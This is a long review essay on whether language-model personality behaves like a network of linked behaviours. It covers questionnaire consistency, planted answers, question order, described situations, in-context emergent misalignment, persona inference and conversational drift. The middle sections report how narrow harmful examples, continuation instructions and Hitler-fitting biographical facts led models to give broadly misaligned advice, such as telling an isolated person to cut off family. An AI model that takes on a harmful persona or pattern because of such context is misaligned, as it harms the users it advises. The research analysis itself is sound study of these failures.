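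Keeping the conversation history increased Claude-3.5-Haiku's percentage of matching answers in four of the five tests but lowered the consistency of its trait profile in all five. When the item wording varied, matching answers rose from 28 to 65 percent while profile consistency fell from 83 to 66. Consistency may have fallen because the history made the five trait scores more alike, so rescaling magnified the small differences that remained.

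Including the conversation history made DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, much less consistent. In the full-size version, matching answers fell from 64 to 14 percent. Sandhan and colleagues report that the model sometimes looked for a pattern the user might expect, sometimes tried to match its earlier answers, and sometimes followed the majority of them. They left the model out of their main analysis, but it may be the best guide to current models, many of which also reason before answering. Tosato and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, likewise found that including the history could make open models' answers more variable.

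### Why separate runs come to agree

Conversation history doesn't obviously make three runs more likely to match, because nothing passes from one run to another. Suppose a model agrees with every statement 80 percent of the time in separate conversations. Three runs then match on 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52 percent, of the items. If the model instead repeats its first answer throughout a conversation, the three runs match on every item 52 percent of the time and on none otherwise, so the average is still 52 percent.

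The average rises only if the history makes the model's usual answer more likely. If the model gave its usual answer 95 percent of the time, three runs would match on 86 percent of the items. The gains in the table therefore suggest that different conversations move toward the same pattern of answers. Answers that support one another could produce this, as the network theory would predict, but so could an assistant character that becomes clearer with each answer, or a growing preference for one letter.

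A model that preferred the letter (B) and chose it in every conversation would score as perfectly consistent in these tests, because the letters kept their meanings. In the option-wording test, (A) stood for "Strongly agree," "Completely Aligned" or "Perfectly Compatible," and in the option-order test it meant "Strongly agree" wherever it appeared in the list.

Conversation history also changed the trait scores. The shifts were largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, though Sandhan and colleagues charted them without listing the numbers. Of the four models they compared in detail, Gemini-1.5-Flash changed its answers least. The researchers suggest that models that are better at using context shift more, but their next experiment makes this doubtful.

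### Planted answers

The four models normally chose option (C), "neither accurate nor inaccurate," for only two or three of the 120 items. Sandhan and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that the model appeared to have chosen (C) every time. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose it for about 30 to 35 items, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

The models whose answers had changed least when they could see their own earlier answers were thus the ones that followed planted answers most closely. Copying earlier answers would explain both results. A model's own earlier answers are mostly its usual ones, so copying them changes little, whereas copying planted answers changes a lot. A small shift in trait scores is therefore poor evidence that earlier answers have little influence.

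The researchers conclude that the two GPT models answer partly from an intrinsic personality and the other two purely from the history. The experiment shows that earlier answers affect later ones, and links between the content of particular items can't easily explain this, since having no view on poetry gives little reason to have no view on being organized. But (C) is an awkward choice of planted answer because it means the same for forward- and reverse-keyed items. A model that picks it repeatedly could be copying a letter, inferring that the speaker won't describe itself, or inferring that the user wants neutral answers.

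### Separating letters from content

Planting an answer with a direction would be more informative. Suppose the history contains "very accurate" as the answer to "I like to go to parties." The researcher then measures how much this raises the model's agreement with a forward-keyed item, such as "I like people," and with a reverse-keyed one, such as "I avoid crowds." If c is the effect of repeating the answer and d the effect of its content, and both are equally strong for the two items, the changes in agreement are

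$$\Delta_{\text{forward}}=c+d,\qquad \Delta_{\text{reverse}}=c-d.$$

If agreement rises by 0.5 points on the forward-keyed item and by 0.1 on the reverse-keyed one, c is 0.3 and d is 0.2. Most of the spread would then come from repetition, although the forward-keyed item alone would have looked like good evidence of a trait. Reversing the letters halfway through, so that (A) means "very inaccurate," would also separate repeating a letter from repeating agreement.

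The content effect d could still come from an inferred character or from direct links between items. A researcher would have to measure d for many pairs to tell which.

Sandhan and colleagues ran something close to the first part of this test. They collected 38 pairs of statements with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others," and 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say." The models answered the similar pairs consistently but did badly on the opposite ones, as expected if they repeat earlier answers. However, the researchers do not report results for the same pairs without conversation history, and response bias produces the same failure even when every item has its own conversation. It is also unclear whether they used raw ratings or ratings already reversed for reverse-keyed items. With reversed ratings,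 a perfectly consistent respondent would fail on the opposite pairs.

In their experiment with fictional characters, the two GPT models played 32 characters from works such as *Harry Potter* and took a 44-item questionnaire. The prompt described the character, so under an inferred-character account, earlier answers should add little. But keeping the conversation history raised the share of matching answers from 35 to 51 percent in GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 35 to 48 percent in GPT-4-Turbo. Agreement with human ratings of the characters hardly improved, rising from 67.9 to 68.7 and from 68.6 to 68.9 respectively, on a scale where random answers scored 67.4. The history seems to have made the answers more repeatable without making them much truer to the character. This favors the repetition explanation, although a character description leaves many questions open, and earlier answers could legitimately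 settle some of them.

### Answers that change as questions accumulate

Earlier questions might affect a model's later answers even if the model can't see how it answered them. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Display Human-Like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, varied how many personality questions a model saw. With more questions, the models described themselves as more extraverted, less neurotic and generally more desirable. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations, a very large effect. The researchers think this happens because a model can infer from a series of such questions that someone is assessing its personality.

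Reverse-keying all the questions made the shift smaller but did not remove it, so a tendency to agree can explain only part of it. The rest depends on the content of the questions and moves several traits at once in the direction that people approve of. That pattern fits an inferred character, or a guess about what the user wants, better than it fits separate links between pairs of behaviors.

In the other study, Sandhan and colleagues let GPT-3.5-Turbo keep only its most recent questions and answers. The more pairs it kept, the closer its scores came to those it gave with the full history. Since each pair adds both a question and an answer, the change could come from the questions, which would be the effect Salecha and colleagues describe, or from the answers. Removing the answers from the history but keeping the questions would show which.

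### The order of the questions

If earlier answers influence later ones, the order of the questions may matter. Sandhan and colleagues compared a random order, an order that grouped the items by trait, and one that rotated through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo each kept nearly the same trait profile in all three orders, as people do in similar experiments. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped. These are the two models that copied the planted answers completely. If a model tends to repeat its answers, a run of items it mostly agrees with can lead it to agree with the next trait's items too.

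*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) also reported no significant order effect in GPT-3.5-Turbo, after comparing the original order of a 44-item questionnaire with a fixed shuffle and with random shuffles. That may be slightly too strong. Average extraversion was 4.11 in the original order and 3.94 in random orders. The difference is small on a five-point scale, but given the published spreads and 100 runs per order, which the description implies, it is nearly three standard errors and should be significant.

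Total scores can hide order effects that cancel out, so some researchers study pairs of questions. In a 1997 Gallup poll, half the respondents rated Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's, and the other half did the reverse. When Clinton came first, 50 percent called him honest, compared with 57 percent when he came second. For Gore, the share fell from 68 percent when he came first to 60 percent when he came second. The share of people who gave different answers for the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1 and 22.5 percent.

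The QQ equality is the prediction that these two shares are equal. With A and B for the questions, and each pair of answers in the order given, it states that

$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, no})+P_{AB}(\text{no, yes})=P_{BA}(\text{yes, no})+P_{BA}(\text{no, yes}).$$

QQ stands for "quantum question" because psychologists derived the equality from a model of judgment based on the mathematics of quantum measurement. The equality doesn't require anything quantum in the brain, and it held approximately in 72 sets of human data.

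Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, shows that plain repetition satisfies it too. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the chances of "yes" when each question comes first, the two answers differ with probability

$$(1-r)\,[a(1-b)+b(1-a)].$$

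Swapping a and b changes nothing, so the order doesn't matter. In the Gallup poll, an r of about 0.4 would reproduce the changes in both men's ratings, but then 30 percent of people would give different answers, and only 22 percent did. Evidence from other surveys also counts against simple repetition in people. For language models, repetition is one of the main explanations a researcher would want to exclude, but satisfying the equality would not rule it out.

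Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba. He inserted each possible first answer into the conversation as the model's own reply, then measured the probabilities for the second answer. The equality held to within 2 percentage points for 5 pairs and failed for the other 13.

However, the test provided little evidence about why. For 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the measured answers were saturated, meaning that one option had a probability above 99 percent. If a model would almost certainly say "yes" to both questions anyway, a tendency to repeat "yes" can't noticeably change its answers, so a weak tendency looks the same as a strong one. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll left 7 of 8 pairs saturated.

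Swapping the option letters also changed some results. In 13 of the pairs, (A) and (B) stood for the options, and swapping them changed the verdict on 4. In one pair, the difference between the two sides of the equation went from −0.56 to +0.92. A study of personality items would also need to swap the letters, and to use items whose answers are not nearly certain from the start. Kang's method of inserting every possible first answer would suit such a study well, because it measures the effect of answers that the model would rarely give by itself.

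### Described situations

In the network theory, a situation can change some components directly, and the change then spreads to others. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether situations change a language model's trait scores. They gave a 60-item five-factor questionnaire before and after describing a situation. The situations were six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or unemployment.

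In GPT-4o-mini, the places had almost no effect, but two of the events changed some trait scores. After the description of a divorce, extraversion fell by 10.3 points and agreeableness by 5.6, while neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Unemployment had similar effects on extraversion and neuroticism. For marriage, childbirth, graduation and a new relationship, the margin of error for the change in every trait included zero.

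The study also covers other models, but some of its detailed results are hard to trust. In the tables for the places, the changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b are constant multiples of Gemini's. In those for the events, they are constant multiples of the human values. Separate measurements would not normally produce this pattern.

Even GPT-4o-mini's results are weak evidence about spread. The prompt included the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, with instructions to immerse itself in the situation and retake the test. A model could follow these instructions by giving the answers that people expect of someone who has just divorced. Retaking the test may also change the scores. When the prompt initially assigned GPT-4o-mini a highly neurotic personality, its neuroticism score fell by 2.7 points after the divorce, but it also fell by 2.8 in the work situation. With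 a calm personality, the score rose by 6.2 after the divorce and by 1.4 in the work situation, so the divorce itself probably had an effect in that case.

A milder change of context had a smaller effect in an older model. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to write a short emotional story before it took the questionnaire. They concluded that this did not change its personality, but their averages suggest a modest effect. Neuroticism was 2.45 after a story about anxiety and 2.00 after one about calmness, a gap of about twice the usual variation between runs, while agreeableness differed by only 0.08. Although the model wrote the story itself, the gap is not clear evidence that one behavior spread to another, because the user had asked for the story and its emotional words were still in the context when the model rated itself.

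Models that play a described person can also change too little between situations. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, found that simulated people with fixed written profiles behaved almost the same in every situation, while real people varied much more. A detailed profile may keep the answers from changing unless the prompt stresses that the situation should affect them, as the prompt about divorce did.

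Here too, a researcher could use separate conversations, describing the divorce at the start of each one and asking a single item. This would show how the situation affects every component without influence from earlier answers. The researcher could then ask all the items in one conversation, with the same description, to see whether the ratings changed further. If the ratings were the same both ways, the situation alone would explain them. If they did change further, the researcher would need forward- and reverse-keyed items to tell whether the content of earlier answers had influenced later ones or the model had only repeated their letters.

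## When one kind of behavior spreads to unrelated behavior

According to the network theory, a change in one component should spread to others, including some that differ from it in both topic and wording. Questionnaires are a poor test of this, because a model that merely repeats its last answer can look as if one attitude has affected another. A better test is to fill the context with one kind of behavior, ask open-ended questions about something else, and count how often the answers change. The closest experiments concern harmful advice, which safety researchers studied for other reasons.

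### Harmful examples in the context

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after a model is trained on, or shown, a narrow kind of harmful behavior. Researchers first found it after training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate of a trained trait in new domains can be predicted from its rate in the training domain. But training changes the weights, which can alter many behaviors at once without any of them influencing another. Examples in the context don't change the weights, so their effects are closer to what the network theory describes, in which behaviors influence one another.

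Afonin and colleagues reported in 2026 that narrow harmful examples in the context can also produce broadly harmful answers. They explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context strengthened the effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out a problem with the usual design, in which the context repeats pairs of questions and harmful responses and ends with an empty space for the next response. The model has read harmful text, but the layout also prompts it to continue the pattern.

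### The same answers as examples and as documents

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues presented the same harmful answers in two ways. In one condition, the answers appeared as example responses in the usual format. In the other, they appeared as excerpts from documents for the model to consult, without the questions that had prompted them. The answers gave either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. For each topic, the researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers, and the model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 64 questions after each set.

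Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave every answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning roughly how harmless and well-intentioned the answer was. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers stayed in the total but counted as not misaligned.

After the financial examples, 30.6 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6 percent after the documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 percent. The gaps, calculated before rounding, were 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points. For each topic, all ten sets produced a gap in the same direction, which would happen by chance only twice in 1,024 experiments. The gap ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports, so a study with a single set of examples could easily have reported a much smaller or larger effect.

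Two people who didn't know which condition an answer came from also rated 320 of the answers. After disagreements were settled, their rates were 31.3 percent for the financial examples and 26.3 percent for the sports examples, compared with 0 and 1.3 percent for the documents. The gap is therefore not caused by the automatic scoring.

Some of the 64 questions were about money, health or physical risk, where reckless advice might carry over simply because the subject is similar. Liu and colleagues removed these, along with questions about illegal acts and people in distress. On the remaining 35, which covered topics such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing, the examples still led to misaligned answers 28.6 percent of the time for finance and 31.4 percent for sports, while the documents did so 1.1 and 1.4 percent of the time. The gap appeared on 21 of the 35 questions for finance and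 22 for sports.

Recklessness has spread from financial tips to unrelated topics, but it is less clear that it has spread to a different behavior. In one published answer, the model advises a person who feels isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. This advice is as reckless as the financial tips, so it could be the same behavior in a new setting. A network theorist would want to know whether recklessness also makes the model more dishonest, vain or unkind. A single alignment score can't show this, because all of those failings lower it.

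### What makes the answers spread

Examples and documents differ in several ways, and Liu and colleagues tested which differences mattered. They presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 responses from the model for each.

| How the harmful answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Examples, with a space for the next response | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
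| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same kind of instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout has no effect if a label says the answers are bad or came from somebody else. An instruction to continue has a very large effect, even for documents, but it produces harmful answers only when the text to continue is harmful. When Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of nearly the same length, the model gave no misaligned answers with or without the instruction.

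A log in a user's message is only a report of what some assistant said. In a further experiment, the researchers put the harmful answers into the model's earlier turns, as if it had given them in the current conversation. For comparison, they also presented the same answers as the output of a tool, an outside program that a model can call for information. They used 35 new questions chosen to bring out particular traits, and three sets of answers for each topic.

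With no instruction to continue, Gemini gave misaligned answers 4.8 percent of the time after its own apparent financial advice and 1.0 percent after the sports advice. The layout with examples had produced rates between 53 and 68 percent on the same 35 questions. Gemini therefore nearly always returned to normal when the user changed the subject, even after it seemed to have given eight reckless answers in a row. This is probably the paper's most important result for understanding what happens in conversations, although the title and abstract emphasize the larger effects.

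The instruction raised Gemini's rates to about 45 to 52 percent, whether the harmful text came from its own turns or from a tool. With the instruction, xAI's Grok 4.1 had rates of 35.2 percent for finance and 19.0 percent for sports after its own apparent answers, but below 2 percent after tool output. This difference is large, but it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

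### Direct links between contents

If reckless financial advice made other reckless advice more likely through a direct link between the two, it shouldn't matter much who wrote the financial advice. But the documents contained that advice word for word and had almost no effect. This is strong evidence against the simplest direct-link account, in which exposure to one kind of content is enough to make the other more likely.

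Narrowing the account to links between the model's own acts would not help much, because the harmful answers had little effect even in the model's own turns unless something prompted it to continue. The remaining link works only when the context presents the earlier behavior as a pattern to follow, so it is not much like the link between going to parties and talking to strangers.

There is one reason not to dismiss direct links entirely. Developers train assistants hard against harmful answers, so these start from a probability close to zero, and near zero even a strong connection barely shows. In the Ising model, a behavior with a threshold of −7 is active 0.1 percent of the time. An active neighbor with a connection strength of 3, which was enough to lock the three habits into all on or all off, raises this only to

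$$\frac{1}{1+e^{4}}\approx 1.8\%.$$

The examples show that the rate can rise to 30 percent, so the documents' effect must be far weaker, though they may still have some effect. Links among harmless behaviors, such as joking and small talk, would be easier to detect because those behaviors are less rare.

### The character and the request

The inferred-character account explains the document results better. A passage by somebody else or an answer labeled as a bad example gives little evidence about who is speaking now, so neither should change the model's character. The account also correctly predicts that describing a character should work as well as giving examples. With a short description of a misaligned character and no examples, Liu and colleagues got misaligned answers 68.8 percent of the time in the finance version and 42.2 percent in the sports version.

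Suppose that Gemini answers either as its usual assistant, which is never misaligned, or as the reckless character in the description. Dividing the rate of misaligned answers after the examples by the rate after the description then gives a rough probability that the examples lead to that character. In the same experiment, the finance examples gave a rate of 41.4 percent, which implies a probability of 60 percent, and the sports examples gave 23.4 percent, which implies 55 percent. A third version, with false beliefs in place of harmful advice, implies 52 percent. These probabilities are close, which may mean that the same kind of inference produced them. But the calculation fails for the sports documents with the instruction to continue, which produced a rate of 53.9 percent, when the highest rate possible under this assumption is the character's own 42.2 percent.

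The low figures for the log and the real conversation are hard to explain on this account. Eight reckless answers in the model's own turns should be better evidence of its character than eight examples in a user's message. One possible defense is that the log describes some other assistant. Another is that the standard chat format identifies the speaker so firmly as the usual assistant that a few bad answers look like lapses, whereas a page of examples could come from anyone. The second defense is plausible, since training does make assistants hard to shift from their usual character, but the account did not predict this effect. It also implies that inference about character should matter less in ordinary conversations than in these experiments.

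If earlier acts are evidence, more of them should have more effect, at least until the effect levels off, as in the curves Bigelow and colleagues measured. In Liu and colleagues' finance test, the rate of misaligned answers was 40.6 percent with two examples and with eight, but fell to 9.4 percent with 32 and 7.8 percent with 64. The model refused more often as the context grew. Liu and colleagues used only one collection of examples in this test and don't know whether the number, the length or the particular examples caused the fall. Still, we wouldn't expect a fall if examples worked by accumulating either evidence or links.

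Instruction-following explains more of the pattern than either account. People often tell a language model what to do by giving it examples followed by a blank space, and adding an explicit instruction increases the effect. A model following an instruction to continue the text should produce harm when the text is harmful but not when it is safe, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is what they found. In the conditions with the instruction, it is doubtful that the result counts as spread, since the user has asked the model to apply the earlier attitude to the new question.

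Even so, instruction-following does not fully explain the behavior. Grok mostly complied when the request came after its own turns, but not when the same request came after tool output. It may have treated its own answers as better evidence of how it should behave, or its developers may have trained it to distrust text from tools.

### Models that showed no gap

The effect is also far from universal. With examples instead of documents, Grok's rate of misaligned answers rose by 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose by 6.2 points for false beliefs and barely changed for finance. Liu and colleagues found no gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and no consistent gap in a group of open Qwen and Mistral models, which mostly refused or became incoherent.

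The first three of these models gave only 32 answers per condition. If 5 percent of a model's answers were abnormal, a sample of 32 would still contain none about one time in five, so small effects may have gone unnoticed. But a gap of 30 points would have been hard to miss. If this kind of spread followed from how language models learn from text, it should appear in most of them. The differences between models suggest that it depends on how developers train a model to treat examples and roles.

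### How general the spread is

The financial and sports examples had almost the same average effect on questions unrelated to either topic. This looks more like a general change than a set of separate links from particular advice to particular answers. But the averages could be similar even if the two sets of examples affected individual questions quite differently.

The earlier test for pair-specific spread would give clearer evidence. If finance and sports examples bring out the same reckless character, they should change the answers to the same questions in the same proportions. Liu and colleagues have published the model's answers, so the comparison would need no new experiment.

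A test of retrieval, in which software looks up documents related to a user's question, allows a rough comparison of near and distant topics. The model received a mixture of harmful and safe documents with an instruction to follow their behavior. For finance, 18.8 percent of its answers to financial questions were unsafe, but only 2.7 percent of its answers to the 64 broader questions were misaligned. This fits the network theory, under which spread should weaken with distance. However, the two percentages measure slightly different things, and for sports, the broad effect was about as large as the effect on the topic itself, though only 22 broad answers could be scored.

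### Harmless facts about a person

When a model that has learned to give harmful advice also behaves badly on other subjects, it may simply be applying the same attitude to them. Biographical details avoid this problem, because a person's birthplace or taste in music has no obvious connection with, for example, their views on women. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the context with questions and first-person answers that fitted Adolf Hitler without naming him. Each answer was harmless on its own and would also be true of many other people.

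Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time when given about six facts, and nearly always when given 15. In separate conversations that began with the same facts, the researchers asked it five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its average alignment score on these questions fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100.

Direct links between pairs of behaviors do not explain this very well. The model would need to have learned that a taste for certain music makes particular political opinions more likely, which is hardly true of people in general. The facts have their effect because together they point to one man whose opinions the model has learned. On a wider selection of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74, because many of the answers hardly changed with the speaker.

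The failures fit this explanation too. Berczi and colleagues put as many as 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds in the context, with essentially no effect, although such examples had produced broad changes when other researchers trained models on them. A list of bird names does not identify a well-known person, so the model has no character to adopt.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) added a control that would be useful in other studies of spread in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 such facts about historical figures, including Charles Darwin, or about typical people of a period. They then compared false statements that the person would have believed with false statements that the person would have rejected, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a statement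 is true.

After 32 facts, the probe scored statements that the person would have believed as less false than the others. The difference was about half as large as when the instructions named and described the person. Sturgeon and colleagues found no such difference when they mixed facts from several people's lives. The mixed contexts contained the same sort of facts, so if the difference came from links between single facts and single beliefs, some of it should have remained. If it came from an inference about who is speaking, it should have disappeared, because no one person fits all the mixed facts.

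None of this requires the model to have changed its character without being asked. A reader who tried to repeat Berczi and colleagues' experiment found that the model sometimes said the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and agreed that the effect is largely role-play. The model is still inferring which person to play, but it starts by guessing that the user wants it to play someone.

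A model can also adopt a character's name without fully adopting the character. With enough facts, GPT-4.1 gave Hitler's identity about 90 percent of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. If one inferred character determined all its answers, one might expect its stated identity and alignment score to change by more similar amounts. The difference may mean that OpenAI's training protects some behaviors better than others.

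### A chatbot known only from descriptions

A model's training data contains a great deal of text by and about famous people, so the relevant facts and opinions may already appear there side by side. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) avoided this problem by inventing three chatbots. Pangolin always answered in German. Albatross answered only "yes" or "no," and always wrongly. Axolotl used words that begin with a vowel. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, none of which contained an example of that chatbot's behavior.

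The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its earlier turns showed one of the behaviors, and asked what its name was and how it behaved. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, and here the best explanation of a string of German answers is that the speaker is Pangolin. To infer the name, the model had to use descriptions that appeared only in its training data.

GPT-4o succeeded with Pangolin. It gave that name 49 percent of the time with no examples, and at least 84 percent of the time after one or more German answers. But it did not reliably name either of the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's behavior made that name less likely. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. This is fairly weak evidence, because only one of six attempts succeeded, and the model already favored that name.

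The success does show that an act in the context can make something else more likely even though the model has never seen the two together. A link learned from behaviors that appear together in ordinary text could not do this. Imran and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model could infer a description from the German answers and then look up which chatbot fits it. Or training could have placed the name and the description so close together inside the model that German text activates both. The second explanation needs no reasoning about identity and resembles a direct link, except that it connects a behavior with a name instead of with another behavior.

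The experiment also did not test whether the identity leads to further behavior. Each chatbot had in effect only one habit, so answering in German had no second habit to spread to. A simple extension would give each chatbot two unrelated habits, such as answering in German and ending with a proverb, and the model would learn about both only from descriptions. If German answers in the context then made proverbs more likely, something would have to connect the two habits, and the chatbot's identity would be the obvious candidate.

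Imran and colleagues found that descriptions can make a behavior easier to learn, but this involved changes to the weights. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words that begin with a vowel. A version already trained on descriptions of Axolotl used such words half the time after four rounds, while a version without the descriptions took all seven. The first version's tendency to call itself Axolotl rose during the first two rounds, then mostly declined while the behavior kept getting stronger. If the name stood for an identity that was driving the behavior, one would expect the model to keep using it for longer.

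### Opinions that go together

Opinions are a milder case, and the answers do not start as close to zero. Chuang and colleagues, in *Beyond Demographics* (2024), used a survey to find which opinions tend to go together in people. They then had a language model play a person with one given opinion and compared its views on other topics with those of real people. The single opinion brought the model's answers closer to people's on related topics, but not on unrelated ones. Demographic information alone did not help much.

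An opinion on one subject affected opinions on only some others, whereas a general tendency to agree would have affected all of them. Chuang and colleagues call the human pattern a belief network, but they found it with latent factors, which sort topics into groups. The result therefore shows spread within a group, but not that one opinion affects another in the same group more strongly because the two are directly connected, which the network theory would need.

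The opinion was also part of the description of the character the model was to play, so it served as a fact about that character, not as something the model had done earlier. As with Zhang and Ma's later digital twins, the model may simply have relied on what it had learned about which answers go together in people.

### Attitudes after writing an essay

People who argue for a position they don't hold often move toward it, and psychologists usually find that they move further if they feel they chose to argue for it. The classic explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that people are uncomfortable when their behavior conflicts with their attitudes, and relieve the discomfort by changing their attitudes. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this effect. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about a topic in statistics, and then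 rated him on four questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia. The researchers instructed it to ignore the essay and rely on its general knowledge.

The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essay. In standard deviations of all the ratings combined, the average was 1.04 after a favorable essay, about 0 after the neutral one and −1.03 after an unfavorable one. Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are large compared with those in people.

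A second experiment with 900 runs compared essays assigned to the model with essays it supposedly chose, although the instructions said that one side would be more useful. The gap between essays on opposite sides was 1.76 when the researchers assigned the side and 2.32 when the model chose, about a third larger. Differences in essay quality did not explain the increase. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human sense of self.

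The data do not require so strong a conclusion, but the effect of choice does fit the inferred-character account, which predicts a weaker effect for acts that the user requested. Mere exposure to a favorable essay would not produce a difference, and neither would simple instruction-following, since the model had been told to disregard the essay in both conditions. However, the two conditions necessarily used different wording, and small changes in wording can affect a model's answers for unknown reasons.

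In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) made this last objection and repeated the first experiment three times with a new variation, in which either the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every condition. An essay can therefore affect the model's ratings even if the model didn't write it and doesn't appear to have written it.

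Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments do not directly explain why the effect was larger when the model chose its essay. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only a humanlike pattern of behavior, and that their new data invalidated the criticism. The two groups disagree about whether the model has anything like a self, but they agree that the basic shift in ratings occurs.

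The main weakness of this result as evidence for the network theory is that all four ratings concerned the subject of the essay. They rose and fell together, which could mean that they are parts of an attitude that support one another, but the essay could also have pushed each of them separately. To look for spread, a researcher would have to ask about things the essay didn't mention, such as other leaders or press freedom, and see whether the changes followed the connections among people's opinions or whether everything became more positive.

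The results for the essays and the reckless advice differ on whether it matters who wrote the text. An essay by the user changed what GPT-4o said about Putin, while harmful documents barely changed Gemini's answers on other subjects. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a likely reason seems to be how closely the text relates to the later question. Arguments about Putin are directly relevant to a rating of Putin, so they can affect it no matter who makes them. Bad financial advice in a document is irrelevant to coping with loneliness, unless the model takes the document as a guide to how it should behave.

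## Drift and stable states in long conversations

The network theory also predicts that strongly connected behaviors will settle over the course of a conversation into a stable pattern that can outlast whatever started it.

### What strong connections predict

A larger version of the example with three habits shows how this works. Suppose a person has a hundred sociable habits, each with a threshold of −4. Connections add 8 to a habit's total if all the other habits are active, 4 if half of them are, and nothing if none are. A friend's encouragement adds the same push, h, to every habit. The share of active habits, s, then settles where

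$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-4+8s+h)}}.$$

The table shows where it settles as the push slowly rises and then slowly falls. A negative push means the friend discourages going out.

| Push | Share active while the push rises | Share active while the push falls |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 1% | 1% |
| −1.0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 99% |
| 1.1 | 99% | 99% |

Without any push, the person has two stable states, one with 2 percent of the habits active and one with 98 percent. In the low state, raising the push from 0 to 1.0 changes little, but a slightly stronger push activates nearly all the habits. If the friend then moves away and the push returns to 0, 98 percent of the habits stay active. This persistence after the trigger is gone is called hysteresis, and only active discouragement returns the person to the low state.

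The same person recovers from small disturbances. If an illness reduces the share from 98 to 68 percent and all the habits then adjust step by step, the share rises to 81, 92 and then 97 percent. If the illness reduces it to 40 percent, it keeps falling, to 31, 18 and then 7 percent.

To test whether a language model has two stable states, a researcher could write the user's messages in advance and run the conversation many times. If it has them, the later replies would be mostly warm in some runs and mostly cold in others, with few runs in between. The researcher could also make the user slightly ruder with each message. If the model's patience, humor and helpfulness all dropped at about the same turn, that would suggest a sudden switch between states. To test for recovery, the researcher could insert one cold reply and count how many turns its effect lasts.

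Hysteresis would mean the model stays cold after the user becomes polite again. But the rude messages are still in the context, so the model may only be responding to them.

Such patterns would be evidence against a fixed trait, because with a fixed trait, repeated runs should vary around a single level. But either direct links or an inferred character could produce them.

### Divergence that levels off

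Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied whether models move further and further from their instructions as a conversation gets longer. They compared each model with GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the same conversation. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

where q(y) is the tested model's probability for a possible next token and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. If the two models agree completely, D is 0. If one gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent and "no" 10 percent, while GPT-4.1 gives each 50 percent, D is 0.37.

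The tested models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In one task, they rewrote a passage over eight turns. The result had to have exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, but later messages asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other task, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as booking a flight, in conversations with an automated agent.

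The divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing without limit. In the customer task, it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered these averages by 6 to 12 percent. Another model scored the customers on staying in character and pursuing their goal, and the reminders raised this score from just under 3 to about 3.4 out of 5.

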